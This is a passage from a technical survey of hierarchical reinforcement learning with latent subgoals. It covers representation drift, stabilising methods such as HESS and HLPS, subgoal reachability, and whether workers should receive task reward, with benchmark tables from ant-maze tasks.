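The world model can decode any of the manager's goals into an image. In one maze, the decoded goals showed first a purple wall, then the reward object, and then the wall behind it. In Pong, they showed a higher score. These goals clearly correspond to something in the world, but they are individual latent states, and neither loss gives the direction between two such states a consistent meaning.

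### Latent subgoals from fixed datasets

Much of the recent work on latent subgoals descends from *HIQL* (2023), an offline method. HIQL and its successors use target-state goals, not directions.

HIQL first learns a value function $V(x, y)$ that estimates how good state $x$ is for reaching a final target $y$. With a reward of −1 for every step before arrival, a higher value means fewer steps left. The manager then learns from pairs of recorded states $c$ steps apart by minimising

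$$-\exp\big(\beta\,[V(x_{t+c}, y) - V(x_t, y)]\big)\, \log \pi\big(\phi(x_{t+c}) \mid x_t, y\big)$$

The manager learns to imitate the recorded data, with much more weight on stretches that brought the agent closer to $y$. The worker learns in the same way to choose actions that lead to $\phi(x_{t+c})$. Since every training subgoal comes from a recorded state, the manager is less likely to output impossible ones.

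The value function is the weak point. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the values that an ordinary network learned in an ant maze. The network wrongly gave high values to places just across a wall from the target. A network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, and points just on either side of a wall have similar coordinates.

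Their method, LAVL, keeps HIQL's two levels but computes the value as a latent distance:

$$V(x, y) = -\lVert \phi_S(x) - \phi_G(\phi(y)) \rVert$$

The current state and the target go through different encoders, $\phi_S$ and $\phi_G$, so the distance doesn't have to be the same in both directions. LAVL also penalises large jumps in value between neighbouring states.

Kang and colleagues tested it on 22 datasets from OGBench, a standard collection of offline tasks, with eight runs each. The table shows some of the success rates. The "stitch" datasets contain only short recordings, so the agent has to combine pieces of several to cross the maze. OTA, from 2025, is another improvement on HIQL.

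| Task | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant ant maze | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| Giant ant maze, stitch | 2% | 37% | 82% |
| Giant humanoid maze | 12% | 92% | 83% |
| Moving one cube with a robot arm | 15% | 9% | 83% |
| Robot-arm scene with several objects | 38% | 30% | 88% |

LAVL scored best or tied for best on 20 of the 22 datasets. When Kang and colleagues replaced its value function with one that uses a single encoder, as in Hilbert representations, it did about as well in the giant ant maze but fell below 20% on the robot-arm scene. Two designs that enforce other properties of true distances gave a similar result. A strict geometry can therefore work well in mazes but hurt performance on other tasks.

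Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, kept HIQL's latent target states but changed the worker to choose several actions at once. Average success over nine OGBench tasks rose from 42% to 53%, with four runs per task. Most of the gain came from long mazes, and results with robot arms were mixed. Since the main change was to the worker, the gain shows that poor execution limited HIQL on some tasks, but it provides little evidence about the latent space.

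### A direction that is right here and wrong overall

Even on a perfect map of the floor, the direction to a target may not be the direction the ant has to walk. Suppose a corridor runs 8 units east from the ant's starting point at (0, 0), then 8 units north, then 8 units west to the target at (0, 8). The target is 8 units due north of the start, but the ant has to set off east and walk 24 units to reach it.

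| Ant's position | Direction to the target | Direction the ant has to walk | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (1, 0) | −0.45 |
| (8, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| (8, 8) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |

An ant that always heads straight for the target would press against the inner wall and never leave the first stretch. It has to go east in the first stretch and west in the last.

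This need not stop a manager like FuN's, which can learn to output "east", then "north", then "west". Each direction only has to be right for the next few steps, and the manager learns the route from experience. The U-shaped latent path that Nachum and colleagues found is good enough for such a manager, but not for METRA's shortcut of pointing straight at a distant target, which has no manager to choose the turns.

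A latent space based on step counts could solve the problem by representing the corridor as a straight line. If the start sits at 0 and the target at 24 along one latent axis, a single direction leads from one to the other. But the encoder has to learn to separate places that look close together, and a network can easily fail at this, as the leaking values in the ant maze show.

For some layouts, no latent space can make straight-line distances exactly match the number of steps between places. In a ring-shaped corridor 40 steps around, with places A, B, C and D at equal intervals, A and C are 20 steps apart, and B and D are each 10 steps from both. If the latent distances were exact, B and D would both have to lie at the midpoint of the line from A to C. But B and D are 20 steps apart, so they can't be the same point, however many dimensions the latent space has.

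The encoder could instead map the ring to a circle, which nearly preserves short distances. The latent direction from A to C then passes through the center of the circle, at right angles to the ring at A. A step either way around the ring has an inner product of almost zero with that direction, so the ant gets almost no reward for setting off, although both routes lead to the target.

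## What happens when the latent space changes during training?

Most of these agents train the encoder while the manager and worker are already using it. The same place in the maze can therefore have one latent vector early in training and a different one later. This is called representation drift.

Suppose the ant has learned that the goal (1, 0) means "east", and training then rotates the latent space so that walking north produces (1, 0) instead. At first, the worker still walks east when it receives this goal. But the cosine between its movement and the goal has fallen from 1 to 0, so it gets less reward for the same behaviour and learns to walk north. The manager, which outputs (1, 0) at a junction where the ant should go east, then has to learn a new command. Every record in the replay buffer with the goal (1, 0) also now pairs a command to go north with a walk east. FuN has no replay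 buffer, so it avoids this last problem but not the other two.

In HIRO, records become outdated because the worker changes. When the latent space drifts, a goal's meaning may change even though the ant walks exactly as before. Relabelling goals to match the recorded actions doesn't fix this, because until the worker adapts, the old goal still explains the old actions perfectly and the record keeps its label.

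### Shifts, scaling and rotations

Drift does more damage to some kinds of goals than to others. Suppose the ant walks from (4, 0) to (7, 4) in latent space. The buffer could store this walk with a target of (7, 4), a displacement of (3, 4) or a direction of (0.6, 0.8), and the walk would match each perfectly. The table shows how the same walk scores against the stored goal after the encoder has changed.

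| Change to the latent space | Distance from stored target | Distance from stored displacement | Cosine with stored direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift by (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Halve every coordinate | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rotate by 60° | 8.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rotate by 120° | 14.0 | 8.7 | −0.5 |

Adding the same vector to every latent state makes a stored target wrong, but leaves a stored displacement or direction correct. Halving the coordinates makes both the target and the displacement wrong, because the displacement now corresponds to a walk twice as long, but the direction stays correct. A rotation makes all three wrong. After a rotation of 60 degrees, the walk the manager originally specified produces a latent displacement as far from the stored one as if the ant had stood still. After 120 degrees, a worker with a cosine reward gets a negative score for that same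 walk.

A small rotation of the latent space shifts targets most when they are far from the origin. Rotating the space by 6 degrees moves a target at (50, 0) by 5.2 units. The same rotation changes a displacement of length 5 by only 0.5 units, and a rotated direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original.

Directions are therefore the most robust of the three, but only as goals. FuN's manager also takes the latent state as input, so even a shift that seems harmless can change its output until it has retrained.

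Real drift is rarely so regular. If training stretches one axis to three times its length, a diagonal movement has a cosine of only 0.89 with its stored direction. The encoder may also rotate its representation of one corridor and leave that of the next unchanged. If the whole space rotated, the agent could estimate the angle by encoding some states before and after the change, then rotate all its stored goals to match, but no single correction works everywhere when the drift is irregular.

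### Measuring drift

*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* includes pictures of a subgoal space in Ant Maze after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 episodes. The space starts as many isolated clusters, which later connect and spread out evenly. Some drift is therefore just the encoder improving. The pictures use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and is mainly designed to keep neighbouring points together. It doesn't preserve directions, so we can't tell from the pictures whether the latent direction for "east" changed.

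Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, put a number on drift. They studied agents that learn to reach goals from images, without a manager. They took $n$ states spread evenly over the environment and measured how far their latent vectors moved between two versions of the encoder:

$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_{\text{new}}(x_i) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x_i) \rVert$$

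They computed this every 40,000 steps in four mazes, with six runs per maze. The latent vectors kept moving throughout training in their own method, DRAG, but almost stopped in an older method, RIG.

For directional goals, $d$ can be misleading. If every latent state shifts by one unit in the same direction, $d$ is 1, although each directional goal still refers to the same movement. It would be more useful to encode the same movement with both encoders and take the cosine between the results, but Castanet and colleagues don't report this.

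Good performance doesn't show that a representation is stable, either. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence, while replaying examples of earlier tasks. Accuracy stayed at 0.95 or higher almost everywhere, but on a task used as a probe, the correlation between the network's activity patterns at different times fell to as low as 0.59. The network wasn't a hierarchical agent, but similar drift could cause problems for one, because a network's later layers can adapt as its features change, while a goal vector stored in a replay buffer stays the same.

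### HESS: holding well-trained features in place

LESSON's triplet loss, which favours slowly changing features, doesn't keep the latent space in one orientation because it depends only on distances between latent states. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole space leaves these distances unchanged, so if noise in training rotates the space, the loss doesn't rotate it back.

HESS, the 2021 method from *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, keeps the triplet loss and adds a penalty for moving:

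$$L_s = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda(x)\, \lVert \phi(x) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert\big]$$

Before each encoder update, the algorithm ranks the recorded triplets by their loss. The weight $\lambda(x)$ is 0.1 for the starting states of the 30% with the lowest loss and zero for all others. States that already fit the training objective therefore tend to stay where they are, while those in newly discovered areas can move freely. Because the latent space has two dimensions, holding three states that aren't in a line in place would prevent any shift, rotation or reflection of the whole space.

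HESS updates the encoder only once every 100 episodes, and the latent space is fixed in between. The worker receives its current latent state along with the raw state, so its reward, the negative distance to a target in latent space, is always the same function of its inputs, even when the encoder changes.

The paper uses an image version of Ant Maze to compare HESS with and without the penalty. The start and target are fixed, and the ant gets a reward only when it reaches the target. The paper plots the latent paths of five walks through the maze's U-shaped corridor at several points in training.

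With the penalty, the part of the latent space near the start barely changed after 250,000 steps. Without it, the whole space kept changing. When the ant was at the start, the manager had to choose a subgoal above the ant's current latent state at 250,000 steps, but to the right of it at 650,000 steps. These directions are roughly 90 degrees apart, so a direction stored at 250,000 steps would have had a cosine of about zero with the latent direction of the same walk at 650,000 steps.

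In learning curves averaged over five runs, the penalty and the extra sampling of badly fitted states helped substantially on image tasks. They helped less when the ant received coordinates instead of images, probably because the encoder for coordinates generalises well even without them. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) later adopted a similar penalty.

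Even with the penalty, drift can mislead exploration. HESS explores by dividing the latent space into cells and sending the ant to cells with few visits. If the encoder moves a familiar corner into an unused cell, the corner looks new again. HESS therefore also checks how close the ant has come to subgoals placed slightly beyond each candidate, which favours directions where the ant can make progress. Removing this check greatly lowered success rates, even with the penalty.

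The paper also ran FuN on Ant Maze, where FuN's success rate was still zero after 70 million steps. The paper attributes this to a poor latent space produced by FuN's training objective. That may well be right, but the experiment doesn't distinguish a poor latent space from an unstable one. The sparse reward could also explain the failure, since it stopped LESSON too.

### HLPS: a Gaussian process over the latent space

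Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, use a smoother encoder instead of a penalty. In their method, HLPS, a neural network first maps each state $x$ to a vector $f$. HLPS treats $f$ as a noisy reading of the true latent state $z$, and estimates $z$ with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs are likely to have similar outputs. The covariance between two states falls with their distance $D$:

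$$\kappa(x, y) = \eta^2 \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,D}{\ell}\right) e^{-\sqrt{3}\,D/\ell}$$

Training sets the size of the variation, $\eta^2$, and the length $\ell$ over which states influence each other. If $F$ holds the network's outputs for several states and $C$ holds their covariances, the best estimate of their latent states is

$$Z = C\,(C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} F$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix.

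Suppose two nearby states have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.2. The formula then sets each state's latent coordinate to 0.7 times its own reading plus 0.2 times its neighbour's, so readings of 1 and 3 become coordinates of 1.3 and 2.3. If an update to the network raises the second reading from 3 to 4, the second coordinate rises by 0.7 and the first by 0.2. The smoothing dampens a sudden change in one state's reading and spreads some of it to the neighbours.

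It does much less against changes that all states share. If both readings rise by 1, both latent coordinates rise by 0.9. If the network rotates all its outputs, $Z$ rotates by exactly the same angle. The training loss doesn't prevent this either, because it also depends only on distances:

$$L = \frac{\lVert f_t - f_{t+1} \rVert}{\lVert f_t - f_{t+c} \rVert}\, \log\Big(1 + e^{\lVert z_t - z_{t+1} \rVert - \lVert z_t - z_{t+c} \rVert}\Big)$$

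This serves the same purpose as the triplet loss. The formulas therefore make local jumps less likely but don't guarantee a stable orientation. Experiments are needed to show whether the latent space stays fixed.

Wang and colleagues compared HLPS with HESS and LESSON, using ten runs per method. In the noisy tasks, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed the ant's position at every step. The table gives some of the final success rates. Ant FourRooms is a larger maze.

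| Setting | Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, reward at every step, 5 million steps | Ant Maze | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| | Ant Push | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| | Ant Fall | 74% | 56% | 54% |
| Noise, sparse reward, 10 million steps | Ant Maze | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| | Ant Push | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| | Ant Fall | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| | Ant FourRooms | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| The same with images | Ant Fall | 74% | 30% | 32% |
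| | Ant FourRooms | 57% | 42% | 21% |

HLPS performed best on every task. In a separate test with noise levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.15, its performance fell less than the other two did as the noise increased.

HESS did worse than LESSON on the noisy Ant Fall task with coordinates, despite its penalty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to HESS's visit counts, which mix visits from different versions of the latent space. Their tasks also used random starting points and targets during training, whereas HESS was designed for fixed ones.

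Some evidence suggests that HLPS did better because its latent space was more stable. On noisy Ant Fall with a sparse reward, HLPS's latent space did not change significantly after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept shifting. An ablation that kept the Gaussian process but used a loss like LESSON's did only slightly worse than the full method, so the Gaussian process seems to matter more than the new loss.

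However, Wang and colleagues tested an agent whose subgoals were the ant's true horizontal coordinates, which never drift. Without noise, it reached only 64% on Ant Maze and 28% on Ant Fall, well below LESSON, so a fixed space is not enough for good performance. Some caution is warranted about these baselines, because HIRO scored 0% on Ant Push here, compared with 92% in its original paper. The new tests required the ant to get within 1.5 units of the target instead of 5, and ran for half as many steps.

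In a transfer test, Wang and colleagues trained HLPS on Ant Fall, then used its encoder and worker as the starting point for Ant Push, with a new manager. The agent learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than one trained from scratch, both with coordinates and with images. This suggests that the latent space and the worker's skills still work together in a new task. Because the encoder and worker were transferred together, we don't know how much each contributed.

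### Re-encoding, slow copies and frozen encoders

Another option is to let the space change and re-encode stored states whenever the algorithm needs them. Recent offline methods do this. In *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training target for a subgoal is the current encoding of a recorded future state. The encoder learns only from the value function and receives no gradient from the policy's loss. On maze tasks, however, Kang and colleagues let the policy losses train the encoder, which slightly improved performance. In both cases, re-encoding keeps the goals in the data up to date, but the policies still have to adapt as the encodings change.

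The clearest measurements come from outside manager-worker systems. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) introduces TeLAPA, an agent that learns a series of grid-world tasks and keeps an archive of old policies. Each policy has a latent vector that summarises its behaviour, and the agent uses these vectors to choose a varied set of old policies to try on a new task. After each encoder update, TeLAPA recomputes every vector from stored episodes. It also penalises the encoder for changing the vectors of a set of reference episodes, with separate terms for direction and length.

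Over 20 runs, TeLAPA had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 51% for a version with a fixed encoder. It also needed 3.35 million steps instead of 5.59 million to reach a target level of performance on revisited tasks. This is good evidence that continuing to train the encoder can improve performance. It doesn't show how much re-encoding the old vectors helps, because the comparison has no version that keeps training the encoder without re-encoding them.

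A slow encoder gives the policies time to adapt. DRAG trains one encoder normally and gives the agent a second copy, whose weights $\hat\theta$ follow the weights $\theta$ of the first:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow (1 - \tau)\,\hat\theta + \tau\,\theta$$

The paper prints the formula with the two weights swapped, which doesn't fit its description of the results. With $\tau = 0.05$, the copy closes half the gap to a fixed encoder in about 14 updates, and with $\tau = 0.01$ in about 69. In Castanet and colleagues' tests, 0.05 worked well, 0.01 was too slow, and using the trained encoder directly was less stable.

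A slowly updated copy of the encoder still rotates, only more gradually, so a goal that stays in the buffer for a million steps will be wrong if the encoder turns by 120 degrees in that time. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) applies the same kind of smoothing to reference points instead of weights. It describes each state relative to the latent vectors of a set of anchor observations, and averages those vectors over roughly the last 1,000 updates.

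Freezing a pre-trained encoder eliminates drift, but it requires suitable data in advance. It can work even on a new task. Nachum and colleagues trained an encoder on Ant Maze, froze it, and found that it worked well in Ant Push, though both tasks depended mainly on the ant's position.

### When a stable space is a bad sign

An encoder can only learn to represent what the agent has encountered. Freezing it before the ant has encountered a movable block may leave the manager with no direction for pushing the block aside.

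This can happen even when the encoder is never frozen. RIG, for example, trains an autoencoder on the images the agent has seen and draws goals at random from the latent space. In Castanet and colleagues' mazes, the agent first explored the area before a U-turn, so almost all its goals lay there. Pursuing those goals produced more images of the same area. With the agent stuck there, the encoder had nothing new to learn, and its latent space became very stable.

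DRAG gives more weight to states that the autoencoder represents poorly, which keeps the space changing as the agent explores. It learned to reach about 80% of the test goals on average, while RIG stayed below 60% even with the best of four more sophisticated ways of choosing goals.

HESS has a similar trade-off in how often it updates its encoder. Updating every 50 episodes instead of every 100 slightly hurt performance, because the latent space was less stable. When the encoder was updated every 500 episodes, the agent rarely learned the image version of Ant Maze. Each update involved the same amount of training, so this encoder also received a fifth as much training overall as one updated every 100 episodes.

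HESS's penalty could also preserve a misleading distance. In its latent space, the two ends of the U-shaped corridor remained fairly close together, which the triplet loss allows. Each end can fit the loss well in its own neighbourhood, so the penalty may hold both in place.

In some agents, drift drives exploration. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that always pursues the same distant goal. As it trains, the latent vectors of frequently visited places move away from the goal's vector. Unvisited places then look closer to the goal by comparison, so the agent goes there next. A penalty that kept the vectors of familiar states from moving could suppress this exploration.

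## How can a worker follow its directions and still fail the task?

A worker can earn a high intrinsic reward while the agent gets a low task return. If the manager's goal points north and the target is to the south, an ant that walks steadily north earns the highest possible intrinsic reward and never reaches the target. An ant can also stray from its subgoals and reach the target anyway.

| | High task return | Low task return |
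|---|---|---|
| High intrinsic reward | The hierarchy works as designed | The worker carries out subgoals that don't help |
| Low intrinsic reward | The worker succeeds without the manager, or the subgoals work as labels | The worker can't carry out its subgoals |

When a worker earns high intrinsic reward but task return stays low, the problem is easy to overlook because the worker's learning curve looks good. It is also poorly documented. The main results for FuN, HIRO and Director are task scores, which don't show how much intrinsic reward the workers earned in failed runs.

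Two observed cases come close to this failure. The ant trained with DIAYN earned its reward by holding poses instead of walking. It had no task to fail, but holding poses would not get it through a maze. In *MRS* (2025), an agent with distant subgoals moved smoothly along straight stretches but cut the corners. If a path runs five units east and then five units north, with the subgoal at the end, the straight line to the subgoal passes about 3.5 units from the corner, so a worker that heads directly for the subgoal leaves the path.

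Most of the other explanations are arguments about what could go wrong. The mismatch could come from a loophole in the reward near the origin of the latent space, representation drift, an encoder that omits something important, or a manager that learns the wrong lesson from experience.

### An encoder that leaves out the block

In Ant Push, the ant has to go around the left of a movable block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead jams the block in its path.

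Suppose the latent state contains only the ant's position. The manager sets a subgoal six units straight ahead, beyond the block, and the ant moves one unit per step. With HIRO's distance reward, walking straight ahead gives a total of −15, while a detour of two units left, six forward and two right gives −33.9. FuN's cosine reward also favours the straight path, because the detour starts at right angles to the goal. A worker that gets better at earning intrinsic reward therefore jams the block more reliably.

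The example shows how the failure could happen, but Ant Push doesn't prove that it does. HIRO's goals also left out the block, yet Nachum and colleagues reported a 92% success rate in 2018. HIRO's manager could set one subgoal to the left of the block, another farther forward and a third to the right. The layout is the same in every episode, so this sequence works even if the agent can't observe the block.

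An omitted variable does more harm when the right route depends on it. If the block started in a different place each time, a manager that observed it could still choose a suitable route for the ant, even if its goals specified only the ant's position. But FuN's manager chooses goals from the latent state and its own memory. If the encoder dropped the block, the manager could neither set a goal for the block nor account for the block's position when choosing the ant's route.

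This explanation fits the failure of end-to-end encoders in the 2018 experiments on learned representations. But Nachum and colleagues did not establish which variables those encoders had dropped, or whether the workers were following their subgoals when the agents failed.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes a related problem in offline agents, where an encoder may keep enough information to predict a subgoal's value but discard what the worker needs to choose an action. For example, two subgoals might each lie ten steps from a junction, one to the east and one to the west. They have the same value at the junction, so an encoder that only had to predict values there could give both the same vector. The worker then could not tell which way to turn.

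The paper addresses this by training the goal encoder on action prediction. During training, the recorded path contains the true subgoal, so the algorithm can check whether the subgoal's encoding is enough to predict the recorded actions. When the agent is in use, the worker receives only the encoding that the manager predicts. This training preserves the information the worker needs, but it doesn't ensure that the manager picks a useful subgoal.

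### A manager that learns from accidents

FuN's manager learns from movements whether or not its goal caused them. This can help early in training, but it can also teach the manager a direction that has no effect on the task.

Suppose the ant can reach the target only through a gate, which opens in half of all episodes. The mechanism also tilts the floor, so the ant slides east when the gate opens and west when it stays shut. The return is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the manager's goal is north, (0, 1), the two updates are

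$$0.5\,(1, 0) = (0.5,\ 0), \qquad -0.5\,(-1, 0) = (0.5,\ 0)$$

Both episodes push the goal east. The worker can then learn to follow that goal by walking east, which earns a high cosine similarity but doesn't open the gate. A conventional policy gradient would learn nothing on average here, and Dayan and Hinton's rule of learning only from obeyed commands would discard both episodes.

This failure follows from the formula, but Vezhnevets and colleagues did not test for it. A test would need an environment like this one, where the experimenter knows which movements cause the reward and which merely accompany it.

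### Subgoals out of reach

A low intrinsic reward can mean that the manager is setting subgoals the worker cannot reach. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* distinguishes subgoals the worker has not yet learned to reach from subgoals that are infeasible. More training helps only with the first kind.

HIRO's manager can choose horizontal displacements of up to 10 units in either direction along each axis, which gives a square with an area of 400. If the ant can walk three units in ten steps, it can reach only a circle with an area of about 28, or 7% of the square. Walls make the reachable part smaller. The manager has to search the whole square, and the worker spends much of its training on subgoals it can't reach.

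*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with HRAC, a method that restricts the manager to subgoals within $k$ steps of the current state. A separate network learns to distinguish these adjacent states from ones farther away, so the limit depends on how many steps it takes to reach a state, not on straight-line distance. For example, a point just behind a wall can fall outside the limit.

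Zhang and colleagues proved that the restriction doesn't rule out the best hierarchical policy in a deterministic environment. Intuitively, a worker heading for a distant subgoal reaches some state after $k$ steps, so the manager can set that state as the subgoal instead and then choose the next one.

This equivalence does not hold when the environment is random. Suppose the floor is icy and the ant may slide to either side of a pillar. With a distant subgoal, it can continue around whichever side it ends up on, but with a nearby subgoal on the left, it has to go back if it slides right. The extended version of the work, *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proves a bound on the loss of value in such environments, which depends on how the environment's states change.

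A purely directional goal has no endpoint that could be too far away, which is part of the appeal of FuN's design. But a wall can still block the direction, so an adjacency constraint for such goals would have to rule out blocked directions instead of distant endpoints.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) takes a stricter approach and penalizes the manager whenever the worker misses a subgoal. The record of a failed subgoal has zero return and marks the episode as over, so the manager gets no credit for anything that happens later. The algorithm also stores a separate record of how far the worker got, with the return from the part it completed reliably.

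Suppose the worker reaches a distant subgoal 60% of the time. The manager could instead set two easier subgoals that the worker reaches 90% of the time each, which gives an 81% chance of completing both. If every miss counts as the end of the episode, the manager learns to choose the easier pair. But this also penalizes misses that the ant could have recovered from as if they had ended the episode.

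Managers can also adapt to an unreliable worker without such a penalty. *SCOPE* (2025) tests a manager and a worker in a text game where the agent crafts items. When the worker is given a fixed sequence of achievable subgoals, with no manager to change the plan, the agent succeeds only 24% of the time. A worker that completed each of five subgoals 75% of the time would succeed about as often. A manager trained with reinforcement learning learns to replace subgoals that the worker often misses with ones the worker can complete.

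### S3 and unpredictable outcomes

A reachable subgoal can still be a bad choice if the worker reaches it only some of the time. In *S3* (2026), Srivastava and Jerath give the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but it reaches the junction more reliably. Their method, S3, gives the manager an extra reward based on how predictable each subgoal's outcome is.

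S3 trains a network to predict where the worker will be $c$ steps after receiving a subgoal. The prediction is a mixture of $K$ bell curves, so it can represent several separate outcomes instead of one average. If curve $k$ has probability $\alpha_k$, mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $m$ is the overall mean, the total variance is

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \lVert m_k - m \rVert^2$$

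The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds the variances along each axis. The first sum measures the spread within each outcome, and the second measures how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the ant gets through the doorway to (4, 0) half the time and gets stuck at (0, 0) otherwise, with a variance of 0.1 per axis around each point. The total variance is 0.2 + 4 = 4.2. A subgoal at the junction with a single outcome and the same spread has a total variance of 0.2.

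In the algorithm's listing, the manager's reward for its $j$-th subgoal is

$$\tilde r_j = r_j - \beta\,(v_j - v_{j-1})$$

where $r_j$ is the task reward collected during that subgoal and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, choosing the doorway first costs 0.42. If the manager then chooses a safe subgoal with a variance of 0.2, it gets 0.40 back. The penalties almost cancel over an episode, which is deliberate. Srivastava and Jerath use a form of reward designed to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

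This limits what S3 can do. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, the doorway followed by the safe subgoal has a total penalty of 0.024, compared with 0.02 for two safe subgoals. That difference would have little effect on a manager with accurate value estimates. S3 can steer the manager away from risky subgoals early in training, before its value estimates account for the penalty being returned later. In the long run, the manager should avoid the doorway only if getting stuck there reduces its task reward.

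Srivastava and Jerath compared S3 with HIRO and HRAC, running each method five times for five million steps per run. The table shows mean success rates and standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 0% ± 0 | 5.9% ± 5.9 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 18.0% ± 18.0 | 13.4% ± 10.1 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 83.2% ± 3.9 | 79.0% ± 6.7 |

S3 clearly did better on Ant Fall, where a badly placed block can make the task impossible. The three methods did about equally well on Ant Maze. On Ant Push, the differences are far too small to show that any method is better. HRAC's mean there equals its standard error, so one run must have succeeded about 90% of the time while the other four always failed.

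HIRO scored far below its published results on Ant Fall and Ant Push, as it did in Liu and Jing's tests, though here it also had only half as many steps. The comparison therefore supports S3 on one task in one setup. It doesn't show that S3 beats HIRO at its best, or that limiting subgoals to adjacent states is a poor idea in general.

Rewarding predictability could teach the ant to stand still, because a motionless ant has a very predictable future. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this in Ant Push by plotting, at three points in training, where the worker ended up after receiving a subgoal. Early in training, the endpoints were scattered, and many fell in the area from which the ant would jam the block. By the end, they clustered towards the subgoal, outside that area.

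The average success rate on Ant Push was only 18.6%. The worker may be following its subgoals while the agent fails the task, but the plots show only selected moments and may come from a successful run. Plotting the same endpoints separately for successful and failed episodes would show whether the worker also follows its subgoals when the agent fails.

### Should the worker receive the task reward?

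If the worker also earns task reward, it can make up for a poor subgoal. An ant might learn to go around a block because pushing it forward leads to failure, even though the manager's goal points straight ahead. FuN's worker receives both rewards, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the intrinsic one.

In 2017, Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested a "purely feudal" version, in which the worker learned only from the intrinsic reward. It did better than the other versions in that comparison, such as the one with absolute goals, but worse than the full agent. They concluded that the task reward is useful to the worker.

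They then varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 while holding the learning rate and the entropy penalty fixed, and plotted the scores after 200 epochs. On *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, higher values of $\alpha$ clearly went with higher scores. On other games, the best value could be lower. FuN had also beaten the flat agent by a wide margin on both *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, so the manager's goals may have been especially useful there, but two games are too few to establish the pattern.

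The best weight probably also depends on how often a game gives points. The experiments limited each task reward to between −1 and 1, and the worker's discount factor was 0.95. A worker that averages a cosine of 0.5 therefore has an intrinsic return of about 10. With $\alpha = 1$, this is worth as much as ten immediate points, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, as much as one. The same weight can dominate the worker's learning in a game where points are rare but hardly matter where they are common.

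In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), Hafner and colleagues object that giving the worker the task reward makes it unclear how much the manager contributes. The worker might solve the task alone, as a flat agent would. FuN's manager update makes this harder to detect because it turns the goals towards the worker's successful movements. The cosine between goals and movements could then rise because the manager is adapting its goals to the worker's movements.

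Hafner and colleagues also wrote that FuN showed no clear benefit over an LSTM agent. That claim seems too strong given FuN's large lead on *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the two agents had different discount factors and memory settings. Their objection still holds, because a high score doesn't show which part of the agent produced it.

Director's worker learns only from its goal reward, so it can succeed at the task only by following useful goals. Director learned a wide range of tasks this way, including the ant mazes with sparse rewards. HIRO's worker doesn't receive the task reward either, so a worker can succeed without it.

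Director still improved when the worker also learned from the task reward, with a weight of 0.5 compared with 1.0 for the goal reward. Across standard benchmarks, this version closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model. On 55 Atari games, its median human-normalized score was higher than DreamerV2's. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the worker can use the task reward to fill in details that the manager's goals are too coarse to specify.

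These results don't really conflict with FuN's. In both systems, the worker can learn from goals alone but does better with the task reward as well. The objection is about how well each version's results support the claim that the manager is useful. Director's success with a worker that never receives task reward is good evidence for it. Director's scores when the worker also receives task reward are weaker evidence, because a flat agent does about as well on many of the same tasks.

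### When a missed subgoal is not a failure

In their 2018 work on learned representations, Nachum and colleagues proposed treating a subgoal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior", rather than the usual description of where the worker should go. In this reading, the manager uses the subgoal to trigger a behaviour, and the result doesn't have to match the subgoal vector.

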